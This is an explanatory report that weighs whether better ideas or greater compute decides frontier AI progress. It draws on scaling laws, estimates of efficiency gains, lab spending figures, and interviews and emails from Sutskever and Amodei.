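# Ideas or scale: can a small AI lab with ten times more compute outpace a large firm with a hundred times more?

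## The question and the concepts it needs

Companies build artificial intelligence (AI) models by running very large calculations on specialised chips. Researchers call the amount of calculation *compute* and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that experts write for governments, names compute, data and algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) as the three inputs that drive progress at the *frontier*. The frontier means the most capable models at a given date and the labs that make them.

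People in the field disagree about what limits progress in AI. Some think it is a shortage of new scientific ideas, which a small team may have as easily as a large company. Others think it is a shortage of chips, electricity, money and the engineering that makes them work together. One way to clarify the disagreement is to ask whether a small lab that gets ten times more compute could outpace a large firm that gets a hundred times more.

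### Two readings of the comparison

The answer depends on what "ten times more" multiplies. In the *level reading*, the numbers are amounts of compute. The lab has 10 units and the firm has 100, so the firm has ten times as much. In the *growth reading*, each party multiplies the compute it has today. If the lab starts with 1 unit and the firm with 10, the lab grows to 10 and the firm to 1,000, so the gap widens from tenfold to a hundredfold.

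A tenfold gap is a realistic starting point. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, uses roughly that gap to separate "compute-poor" labs from "compute-rich" ones in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). According to the paper, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Under the growth reading, the firm would also need hardware that doesn't yet exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. A hundred times that would be ten to fifteen times the world total at that time. A small lab could rent its tenfold increase from existing data centres, but the firm would have to wait for new ones to be built. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024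 and again in 2025, and even at that pace a hundredfold increase would take a little over three years.

### Two hypotheses about the bottleneck

The *scientific bottleneck* hypothesis is that a shortage of new ideas is the main limit on progress. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning test, holds a strong version. According to The Decoder, he thinks anyone who truly understood intelligence could build artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities, for a million dollars in training costs. The *industrial bottleneck* hypothesis is that the main limit is a shortage of compute, infrastructure, capital and large-scale engineering. Toby Pohlen, a founding member of Elon Musk's xAI, replied to Chollet that people at DeepMind, where Pohlen used to work, had once doubted that massive scale was necessary, and that the evidence repeatedly contradicted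 them.

If ideas are the bottleneck, compute matters only up to the amount needed to test them. Most of the firm's additional chips then add little, and the lab has a good chance if its researchers are better. If the bottleneck is the work of testing ideas and scaling them up, decent ideas are plentiful, and whichever organization can try more of them and run the best ones at the largest scale wins nearly every time. A lab's bottleneck may also change, since one that barely has enough compute for its experiments today may be short of ideas after a tenfold increase.

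Both hypotheses assume that one input cannot easily replace another. Economists measure how easily it can with the *elasticity of substitution*. When the elasticity is zero, compute and researchers are useful only in fixed proportions, so more chips without more researchers add nothing. The higher the elasticity, the more easily chips make up for missing researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, raises a related objection to the standard economic model of research, which treats quantity and quality as interchangeable. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and anyone who agrees has a reason to take the small lab seriously.

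### What it means to outpace

In the most demanding sense, a lab outpaces a firm by having the best model at some date. It can also outpace the firm by improving faster, even if it starts far behind and never takes the lead. Or it can discover a new method first, even if the firm then makes the best use of it.

In practice, a lab can be ahead in one of these senses and not in another. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, according to a summary by Globaia, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. So a developer's speed can double for reasons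 other than larger training runs, but this finding doesn't show who has the best model.

It also matters who discovers a method first. Epoch AI points out that copying a rival's methods, or training on its models' outputs (*distillation*), mainly helps a lab catch up. To overtake the rich labs, a compute-poor lab would have to invent better methods faster than they do.

### Three uses of compute

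A lab uses compute for three things. The *final training run* produces the model that the lab releases. *Research compute* goes to experiments, data generation and models that are never released, and at labs with published figures it exceeds the compute used for final runs. *Inference compute* runs trained models, either to answer customers or to do the lab's own work, such as writing code for the next experiment. A shortage of any of the three could slow a lab down, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats them as separate possible bottlenecks.

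The gap in compute for developing models depends on how much each company uses for inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and the combination of research and training. A firm with 100 units that did the same would have 50 left for developing models. A lab with 10 units and hardly any customers could put all 10 into development, so the gap in development compute would be fivefold rather than tenfold.

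Serving customers uses compute, but it also brings in money for the next round of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 and brought in $16.3 billion. Serving accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute bill. Labs don't want that share to rise, according to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026), because spending most of their compute on inference would signal to investors that further training is not worth the money.

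### Scaling laws, efficiency multipliers and effective compute

When researchers train a series of models by the same method and give each more compute than the last, the models' prediction error falls along a smooth curve. A *scaling law* is a formula fitted to that curve. In its simplest form,

error = floor + a / C^b,

where C is training compute and a and b are constants that the researchers estimate. The floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. What compute can reduce is the error above the floor. Take b = 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, and set the error above the floor at 1.00 for a model trained with 10 units. With 100 units it is 0.89, and with 1,000 units 0.79. Each tenfold increase removes the same 11% of what remains, so the absolute gains shrink while the cost of each step grows tenfold.

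A better method reaches the same error with less compute. Its *efficiency multiplier* (often called "compute-equivalent gain" in papers) is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed, so a method with a multiplier of 2 needs half the compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said frontier companies regularly find such multipliers, most around 1.2, some around 2, and occasionally one around 10. *Effective compute* is training compute times the multiplier of the methods in use, so it combines progress from more compute and from better methods.

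In the level reading, the firm has 100 units of compute and ordinary methods, with a multiplier of 1, so its effective compute is 100. The lab has 10 units, so it matches the firm when its methods are ten times as efficient. If the effects of discoveries simply multiply, thirteen of Amodei's small ones, four medium ones or a single large one would be enough. In the growth reading, the lab needs a multiplier of 100 to match the firm's effective compute, but only a tenfold gain in efficiency to improve as fast. The firm's effective compute rises a hundredfold, and the lab's does too if its compute and the efficiency of its methods each rise tenfold.

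This assumes that the firm does not have the new methods. When a discovery reaches competitors (a *spillover*, in economics), both sides' effective compute rises by the same factor, so a tenfold gap stays tenfold, as Epoch AI stresses. The comparison also assumes that a method's multiplier is the same at every level of compute. For some methods the multiplier grows with compute, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains in language models to such *scale-dependent improvements*.

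### What labs spend in 2026

Labs use many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips. A million H100s could handle dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 alongside the latest spending figures. OpenAI's $50 billion is a commitment for the whole year, about triple what it spent in 2025. Anthropic's quarterly figure comes from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The two Chinese figures come from MiniMax's published results (2026) and The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

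| Lab | Chips at end of 2025, in H100 equivalents (90% interval) | Recent spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | about $50 billion on compute in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | – |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | – |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | – |
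| MiniMax | – | $297 million on all research and development, first half of 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) on all research and development, first half of 2026 |

The gaps among the five large labs are less than threefold, and several of the intervals overlap. The gap between the large labs and the small ones is much larger. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic put at least $5.9 billion of compute into training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is about twenty times MiniMax's research and development budget, including salaries. The tenfold gap in the level reading would therefore put MiniMax closer to Anthropic than it is now.

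The large budgets are also growing quickly. You finds that Anthropic's compute spending rises about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft, the companies that build the data centres, together spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training them 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The training trend is less certain for the last two years, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025.

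### How fast methods improve

Estimates of how much efficiency grows each year are uncertain by a factor of several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. Tadepalli pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate of the four measures how much less compute inference takes each year for a model that reaches a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI counts all training compute, including the later stages that teach a model to reason. It gives a best guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and acknowledges that these numbers might have been different on another day.

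The spread comes largely from a lack of data. To measure the rate directly, a researcher picks a level of capability, finds successive models that reached it, and sees how fast the compute they needed fell. Developers often keep that compute secret, so only a handful of models can be compared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of how misleading the result can be. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, it would compound to 5 to the 12th power, or about 240 million times, in a year. A researcher can instead fit a statistical model to many systems at once, but the estimate then depends on the model. Two ways of fitting the same study's data gave gains of 6 and 20 times a year.

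The small open model gpt-oss-20b was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this comparison that training efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

It is also somewhat unclear what the estimates count. The essay's author now thinks that better data, rather than better algorithms, accounts for most of the gains. Distillation in particular makes the gains look larger than they are. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A lab that gains efficiency by copying a larger model depends on someone else's large training run.

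For a contest between a lab and a firm, the most awkward assumption is one that the economist Parker Whitfill criticised in an earlier paper by the same author. The paper treated all labs as equally good at any given date. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower as a result, and the author calls the objection potentially devastating. Differences between labs at one date are exactly what a small lab would live on. A yearly rate for the whole field gives only the length of the head start in methods that the lab would need over the firm:

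| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the figure | Head start worth 10× (level reading) | Head start worth 100× (growth reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | low end of the Epoch AI interval | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.5× | Tadepalli | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI best guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50× | high end of the Epoch AI interval | 7 months | 14 months |

A small lab might conceivably keep a seven-month lead in methods to itself, but keeping a lead of more than three years seems much less plausible, because researchers change employers and read each other's papers.

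## The case that ideas are the bottleneck

Those yearly rates average over many improvements, most of them small. People who think ideas are the bottleneck expect a much larger discovery that would make the usual rate of progress matter less. The best-known statement of this view comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, a small lab with no products. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* in November 2025.

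### From research to scaling and back

Sutskever divides the recent history of AI into rough periods. From 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many things to see what worked. Then GPT-3 and the first scaling laws convinced researchers that one method, *pretraining*, improved reliably with more compute and data. In pretraining, a large neural network learns to predict an enormous body of text. Companies scaled it up from 2020 to 2025. Sutskever expects the next period to look like the first one, except that researchers will have big computers.

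One reason to think ideas are the bottleneck is that pretraining will run out of data. Another is that companies already use a lot of compute, and Sutskever doubts that a hundred times more would transform everything, though it would make some difference. Companies have also moved compute into *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a problem and learns from the score it gets. Sutskever has read on Twitter that they now use more compute for this than for pretraining. Each long attempt takes a lot of compute and teaches the model rather little, so that compute might be better used in other ways.

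Sutskever says there are now more companies than ideas because every company adopted the same recipe. He partly agrees with the Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap and execution is everything, but he also likes a reply he saw online: "If ideas are so cheap, how come no one's having any ideas?" OpenAI, a much larger lab, has published some support for this view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. If so, some probably remain undiscovered, and a small team could find one. But Pachocki's point is that AI systems might soon find many of them, which would favour whoever can run the most systems.

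### What the models lack

Sutskever is looking for an insight into generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He thinks models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He imagines two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. That might explain why a model can do well on hard coding tests yet, in ordinary use, introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. Companies may make this worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on.

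Evolution alone might explain why people learn quickly, because it has already done most of the training. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but with a visual system that took evolution a very long time to produce. The explanation is weaker for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. People learn those well too, so Sutskever concludes that they have a better learning method, and that their existence proves such a method is possible.

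This is the most hopeful part of the argument for a small lab, but Sutskever himself points out a gap in it. Human neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If so, human learning could need little data but a great deal of compute, and a lab that discovered the method might not have enough chips to use it.

Sutskever won't describe the method he has in mind, but he discusses one possible improvement, the *value function*, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is in. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it before the game ends. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it has proposed a complete solution. With a good value function, it could recognise a dead end after a thousand steps and learn from that straight away. But Sutskever thinks that anything a model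 can do with a value function it can also do without one, only more slowly. A value function therefore speeds up learning, while better generalization would be a more fundamental improvement. Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, so large firms also have plenty of time to look for it.

### The cost of past breakthroughs

Sutskever argues from history that great ideas needed very little compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips (GPUs). The transformer, the 2017 design behind almost all language models, used 8 to 64, and Sutskever guesses that 64 GPUs of that time equal about two of today's. He also cites ResNet, a later image-recognition network, and suggests that even o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was not especially compute-heavy. These figures are from memory, but the argument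 hardly depends on their precision. A lab with a tenth of the chips that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 174,000 H100 GPUs. If two of them match the transformer's 64 GPUs, the lab could run more than 80,000 such experiments at once.

Ideas that needed little compute have also had large effects. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares the transformer with seq2seq, an earlier method that Sutskever helped to develop. Three years after seq2seq, the transformer surpassed it at English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute. A 61-fold gain would easily close the tenfold gap in the level reading, but not the hundredfold gap in the growth reading. However, this is a single task, and the figure includes anything else that improved in those three years.

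The same analysis also gives a reason for caution. In some kinds of research, a new capability takes a lot of compute to reach at first, and refinements then reduce the compute needed. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level at the game of Go a year later with about an eighth of the compute. A small lab that is good at refinement may still need someone else to pay for the first stage.

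Patel also asks how Safe Superintelligence, if it has fifty ideas, will know which one is the next transformer and which will fail at scale. He points out that the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that researchers built on it because it kept working as compute increased. Sutskever agrees about the history and concedes that more compute helps in building the very best system, especially when everyone uses the same approach. But he doesn't think proving a different approach takes the largest possible scale, and he says his company has enough compute to convince itself and everyone else.

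This reply is stronger for large discoveries than for small ones. A method that saves 20% of compute can look good in a small experiment by chance, or stop working in a larger one. A model that became an excellent programmer after a hundred hours of practice would be remarkable at almost any scale. Sutskever is looking for a result that large, so his confidence is more reasonable than it would be for a lab collecting small improvements.

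The list of low-compute breakthroughs includes only successes. Each successful experiment may have needed little compute, but the search also included all the failed ones, at every lab that was looking. Most of these breakthroughs did not come from small labs. The transformer came from Google, ResNet from Microsoft and o1 from OpenAI, and only AlexNet came from a university group. These examples are good evidence that important ideas can be tested with little compute, but weaker evidence that small organizations are the ones that have them.

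### How large is the gap in research compute?

Sutskever argues that his company, Safe Superintelligence, has a smaller disadvantage than it seems. At the time of the interview it had raised $3 billion, much less than its competitors. But competitors need a lot of their compute to serve customers. They also need engineers and salespeople, and their researchers have to spend time on product features. This leaves them with research resources closer to Safe Superintelligence's.

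Patel replies that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. Sutskever's company had raised less than that in total, so inference can't explain the whole gap. Sutskever answers that large firms divide their research compute among many projects and several kinds of model, such as text and image models.

Fragmentation can close a gap of this size. Suppose Safe Superintelligence spent its $3 billion evenly over three years, all on experiments. If OpenAI split its budget equally among five or six projects, which is plausible, each would be about as large as the lab's single project. The level reading gives a similar result. If the firm divides the 50 units it has left after inference among five projects, each gets 10, as much as the whole lab. In the growth reading, the firm has 500 units left and would need fifty projects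 to bring each down to 10.

But equal compute per project only makes the lab competitive. A firm with five projects has five chances to find something, and when one starts to work, the firm can move compute to it from the other four. The lab has only one project, so it needs to choose much better than the firm does. The budget argument therefore still depends on the lab having better ideas.

Business Standard's Akshita Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a report in The Economist that Nvidia has invested another $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence since the interview, bringing the lab's total funding to $8 billion. That is less than a quarter of OpenAI's $50 billion compute commitment for 2026. According to NVIDIA (2026), the partnership it announced with the lab in July will increase the lab's compute "by an order of magnitude", which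 closely matches the tenfold increase in this report's question. Sutskever said the company had research worthy of scaling up, which fits his position that compute should follow a good idea. But it also means that the compute he called sufficient in 2025 was not enough for the next step. Outsiders can't judge the idea itself, because the company had not released a product or published a description of its technology when CTech reported on it in 2026.

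### Other candidates for the missing idea

Other prominent researchers also expect a new approach, but they disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks a system can't acquire an adequate understanding of the physical world by predicting text. He wants *world models*, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change, in abstract terms rather than pixel by pixel. A system with such a model could plan by predicting the consequences of its actions before taking them. Palazzolo and Hornstein mention LeCun's company, AMI Labs, alongside Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*.

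David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that systems trained mainly on human data will have trouble going beyond what humans know. They want agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. Sutskever also pictures a superintelligence that learns from experience, something like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who knows little at first but can learn any job by doing it.

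Sutton fits awkwardly among people who play down scale, because his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He and Silver want a better way to turn compute into learning, and an agent that learns by trial and error may need a very large number of trials. If they are right about the missing idea, it could be most valuable to the firm with the most chips.

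Palazzolo reports a narrower claim from Markus Buehler, an engineering professor at MIT, who thinks that large language models can't make new scientific discoveries on their own. He has co-founded a start-up, Unreasonable Labs, to try a different approach. In mathematics, the strong form of his claim is already out of date. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems once their pretraining had improved enough.

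These disagreements matter because a small lab may bet on the wrong idea. Even if ideas are the bottleneck, a particular lab could still be very likely to fail. Singh cites a count of 29 new research labs founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. If each had an independent 2% chance of a decisive discovery, there would be about a 44% chance that at least one succeeded. An investor could reasonably back the whole group while expecting almost every lab in it to fail. FutureSearch's forecasts for individual labs are modest. Its central dates for a first frontier model are 2036 for Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and 2039 for AMI Labs, and both ranges extend to "never".

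### Why a large firm might avoid risky methods

If a new approach is valuable, large firms should want it too, and they can afford to look for one. Sutskever says they favor scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest. A manager who buys more compute for pretraining knows roughly what the company will get for it, but can't predict what open-ended research will produce.

A leader and a follower also have different incentives. Suppose a budget can pay for either a safe project that is certain to yield an efficiency multiplier of 1.2, or a risky one that has a 5% chance of yielding 10 and otherwise yields no improvement. A firm that is ahead can take the safe project and stay ahead. If a lab with a tenth of the firm's compute takes the safe project, it remains more than eight times behind even if the firm makes no progress. The risky project at least gives the lab a 5% chance of catching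 up. So the lab should gamble and the firm may not need to, even if they agree on the odds.

Commercial pressure probably adds to this. The investment firm Radical Ventures argues that ChatGPT's success turned the leading labs into product companies that compete for market share, and that new labs are a response. An investor has an interest in promoting this story, but Sutskever also says he wants to keep his company out of the "rat race" and its trade-offs. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that he is also avoiding OpenAI's methods and has told associates he found a "different mountain to climb".

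Persistence may matter as much as the willingness to start. Sutskever points out that when an experiment fails, the idea may be wrong or the code may have a bug, and researchers often can't tell which from the data alone. They keep going because they already believe that something like this has to work. A company that judges projects by their latest results would tend to cancel such work early. But conviction also keeps people working on bad ideas, and a small lab with one project has less protection against that.

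Large firms can still take risks. A firm with twenty independent projects like the risky one above would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Reasoning models were a real change of method, and they came from OpenAI, which developed o1 while also running a large product business in ChatGPT. NVIDIA credits Sutskever with leading the research behind o1.

### The hundredfold prediction and the record of 2026

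Soon after the interview, Sutskever qualified what he had said about scaling. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports his view that current methods will keep improving and won't stall, but that "something important" will still be missing. A plateau in 2026 would therefore have surprised Sutskever too.

Pretraining did not plateau. OpenAI published the *log-perplexity* of its models from GPT-3.5 onward. This measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in material held back from training, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the mathematical breakthroughs began with a model at about 0.76. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until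 February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. At the old rate, the step from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes these figures as confirmation that pretraining is still improving.

It is less clear that the figures refute the prediction about a hundredfold increase, because probably no one has tried one. If training compute continued to grow about fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase from November 2025 would take until late 2028. But OpenAI already describes its models' new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity as transformative. If the models gained those abilities with much less than a hundred times more compute, either Sutskever underestimated scaling or better methods accounted for much of the improvement. The second explanation would support the broader view that research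 matters most.

OpenAI's data doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, without separating the two, and to a lesser extent to automation. Outsiders can't easily work it out from the scores either, because nobody knows the lowest value log-perplexity can reach. With the illustrative scaling law used earlier (b = 0.05), a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times more effective compute if that minimum is zero, and about 9,000 times more if it is 0.5. Even if outsiders knew the right multiple, they would still need to know how much of it came from chips and how much from methods.

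Other evidence suggests that methods matter more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. A separate Epoch AI analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, finds that reasoning models made a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models also takes a lot of compute, so here too the new method arrived together with new spending.

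The best evidence that progress depends on more than scale is METR's review of Anthropic, which ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause of the company's acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, with a lot of uncertainty. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR who thinks gains in compute efficiency explain much of the recent speed-up. This progress came from better methods, but the AI models that helped produce it were among the strongest in the world, and a small lab may not have comparable models.

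Sutskever's central claim, about generalization, is harder to check with these measures. Log-perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after training on an enormous amount of it. METR's estimate relies on easily verified tasks, which METR acknowledges may cause it to overstate real improvement. A model could set records on both and still need far more practice than a person to learn an unfamiliar skill.

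## The case that scale and infrastructure are the bottleneck

People who think scale is the bottleneck attribute poor generalization to training on too narrow a range of material. Amodei gives an example in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with Patel from February 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a fairly small collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did not help it much with other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, though not very well. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize similarly when companies extend it from mathematics contests to many other kinds of task.

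Amodei admits it is a puzzle that models need trillions of words and people don't, but he guesses that it doesn't matter. He places training somewhere between human learning and human evolution, which would explain why it takes so much data. Sutskever's point about mathematics and programming applies to this comparison too. But if broad training produces a useful model anyway, a company can get past the problem by spending more, without solving it.

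### From chess programs to GPT-3

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton uses 70 years of AI research to argue for favoring compute. Most computer-chess researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, although it grows enormously over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but it stops helping and methods based on search or learning overtake it.

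This is advice about which methods to choose, and a small lab can follow it as well as a large firm. Sutton also describes compute getting cheaper for everyone. His argument favors the large firm only if we add that a rich company can buy an amount of compute now that others will be able to afford only later. If the price halves every two years, spending ten times more buys as much compute as the original budget would buy in about six and a half years, and spending a hundred times more buys as much as it would in about thirteen.

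Amodei had reached a similar view in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", where he argued that clever techniques matter little and about seven things matter a lot. He lists raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal that the model can keep getting better at, and two factors that concern keeping the calculation numerically stable. He still holds this view and thinks reinforcement learning now improves with scale as pretraining did.

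GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, persuaded many others. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern was surprised that a model 117 times larger than GPT-2 showed no sign of diminishing returns beyond what the scaling laws predicted. Gwern considered its 2018 design obsolete, yet GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had built in. The scaling hypothesis is that intelligence comes from applying simple learning methods to varied experience at a large enough scale.

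Gwern also suggests why scale might produce generalisation. When a dataset contains only a few thousand sums, the easiest way for a network to predict them is to memorise them. The internet contains too many to memorise. With that much data, the simplest way to predict the next digit is to do the arithmetic, so training favours a network that has learned how.

GPT-3 supports the scaling hypothesis more strongly than it supports the claim that infrastructure is the bottleneck. By OpenAI's figures, it took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and Gwern gives an estimated training cost of around $5 million. Many organizations could have paid for it, but few believed it would work, so in 2020 the scarce input was arguably the idea that scaling was worth trying.

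### Sutskever's 2017 email

Sutskever himself made one of the strongest early statements of the scale view in a June 12, 2017 update to Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder. OpenAI (2024) published the update during its legal dispute with Musk. Sutskever distinguished between using compute to run one big experiment quickly and using it to run many experiments in parallel. He attributed 95% of progress to the first and thought the second much less useful.

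Universities had once kept up with Google because a large cluster was good only for running more experiments, which was not a great advantage. Then several groups worked out how to use hundreds of GPUs on a single experiment. A rich lab could now run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time, and Sutskever thought the smallest competitive cluster had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. He wanted ten times more GPUs within one or two months.

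Sutskever explained why speed matters in a second email, from July 2017. He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers struggle to keep everything in their heads and improve on it. In the level reading, an experiment that occupies the firm's 50 development units for a week would occupy the lab's 10 units for five weeks, well past Sutskever's limit.

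The 95% figure is an executive's impression, from a message asking for more hardware. Sutskever's predictions from that summer were also mixed. His July email said robotics should be "completely solved" within three years. In February 2016, he had instead written that AI lacked key ideas and that massive clusters mattered less than top people.

These views are more compatible than they seem. The July email says that several key ideas are still missing, but that researchers will find them once they have enough hardware to run the relevant experiments, just as physicists need a big enough particle accelerator. At the time, OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000. By 2025 he thought his new company had enough compute. He may have believed all along that compute is decisive below some threshold and ideas are decisive above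 it. If so, the dispute is about where that threshold lies and whether it keeps rising.

### Who makes the discoveries?

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI concludes that greater efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold compute gap at the frontier, even with help from copying and distillation. He doesn't rule it out, especially if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models, and he stresses that the evidence is limited.

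Ho takes seriously the possibility that poor labs innovate faster. They have to look for savings because they are short of compute, and they lose less money when a gamble fails because their training runs are smaller. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to reduce the memory its models need and a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. But rich labs can run more of the experiments that show whether a method works at scale, and some methods save more compute in larger runs.

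Rich labs can also use higher pay to hire researchers. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while their counterparts at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. Ho estimates that the difference is about twofold after adjusting for living costs. He also points out that many of the most notable discoveries, such as the transformer and o1, came from labs with a lot of compute. He therefore thinks rich labs are more likely to innovate faster.

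In a footnote, Ho concedes that the rich labs may not have needed a lot of compute to make these discoveries, but he still finds it telling that they made them. Good researchers and money attract each other, so compute and discoveries would tend to occur in the same labs even if the discoveries needed little compute. Ho's argument is therefore a good reason to bet against a typical compute-poor lab, but a weaker reason to bet against one that already has some of the best researchers and then gets ten times more compute.

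### What a large firm has to assemble

A firm that wants a hundred times more compute has to increase several inputs together. According to a Stanford University course page, usable compute grows only as fast as the slowest-growing input.

Chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute spending has grown faster than that, so they must be paying more for the same amount of compute, taking a larger share of it, or both. A small lab has to compete with them for chips. US export controls also restrict what Chinese companies can buy, and China is behind in making its own chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

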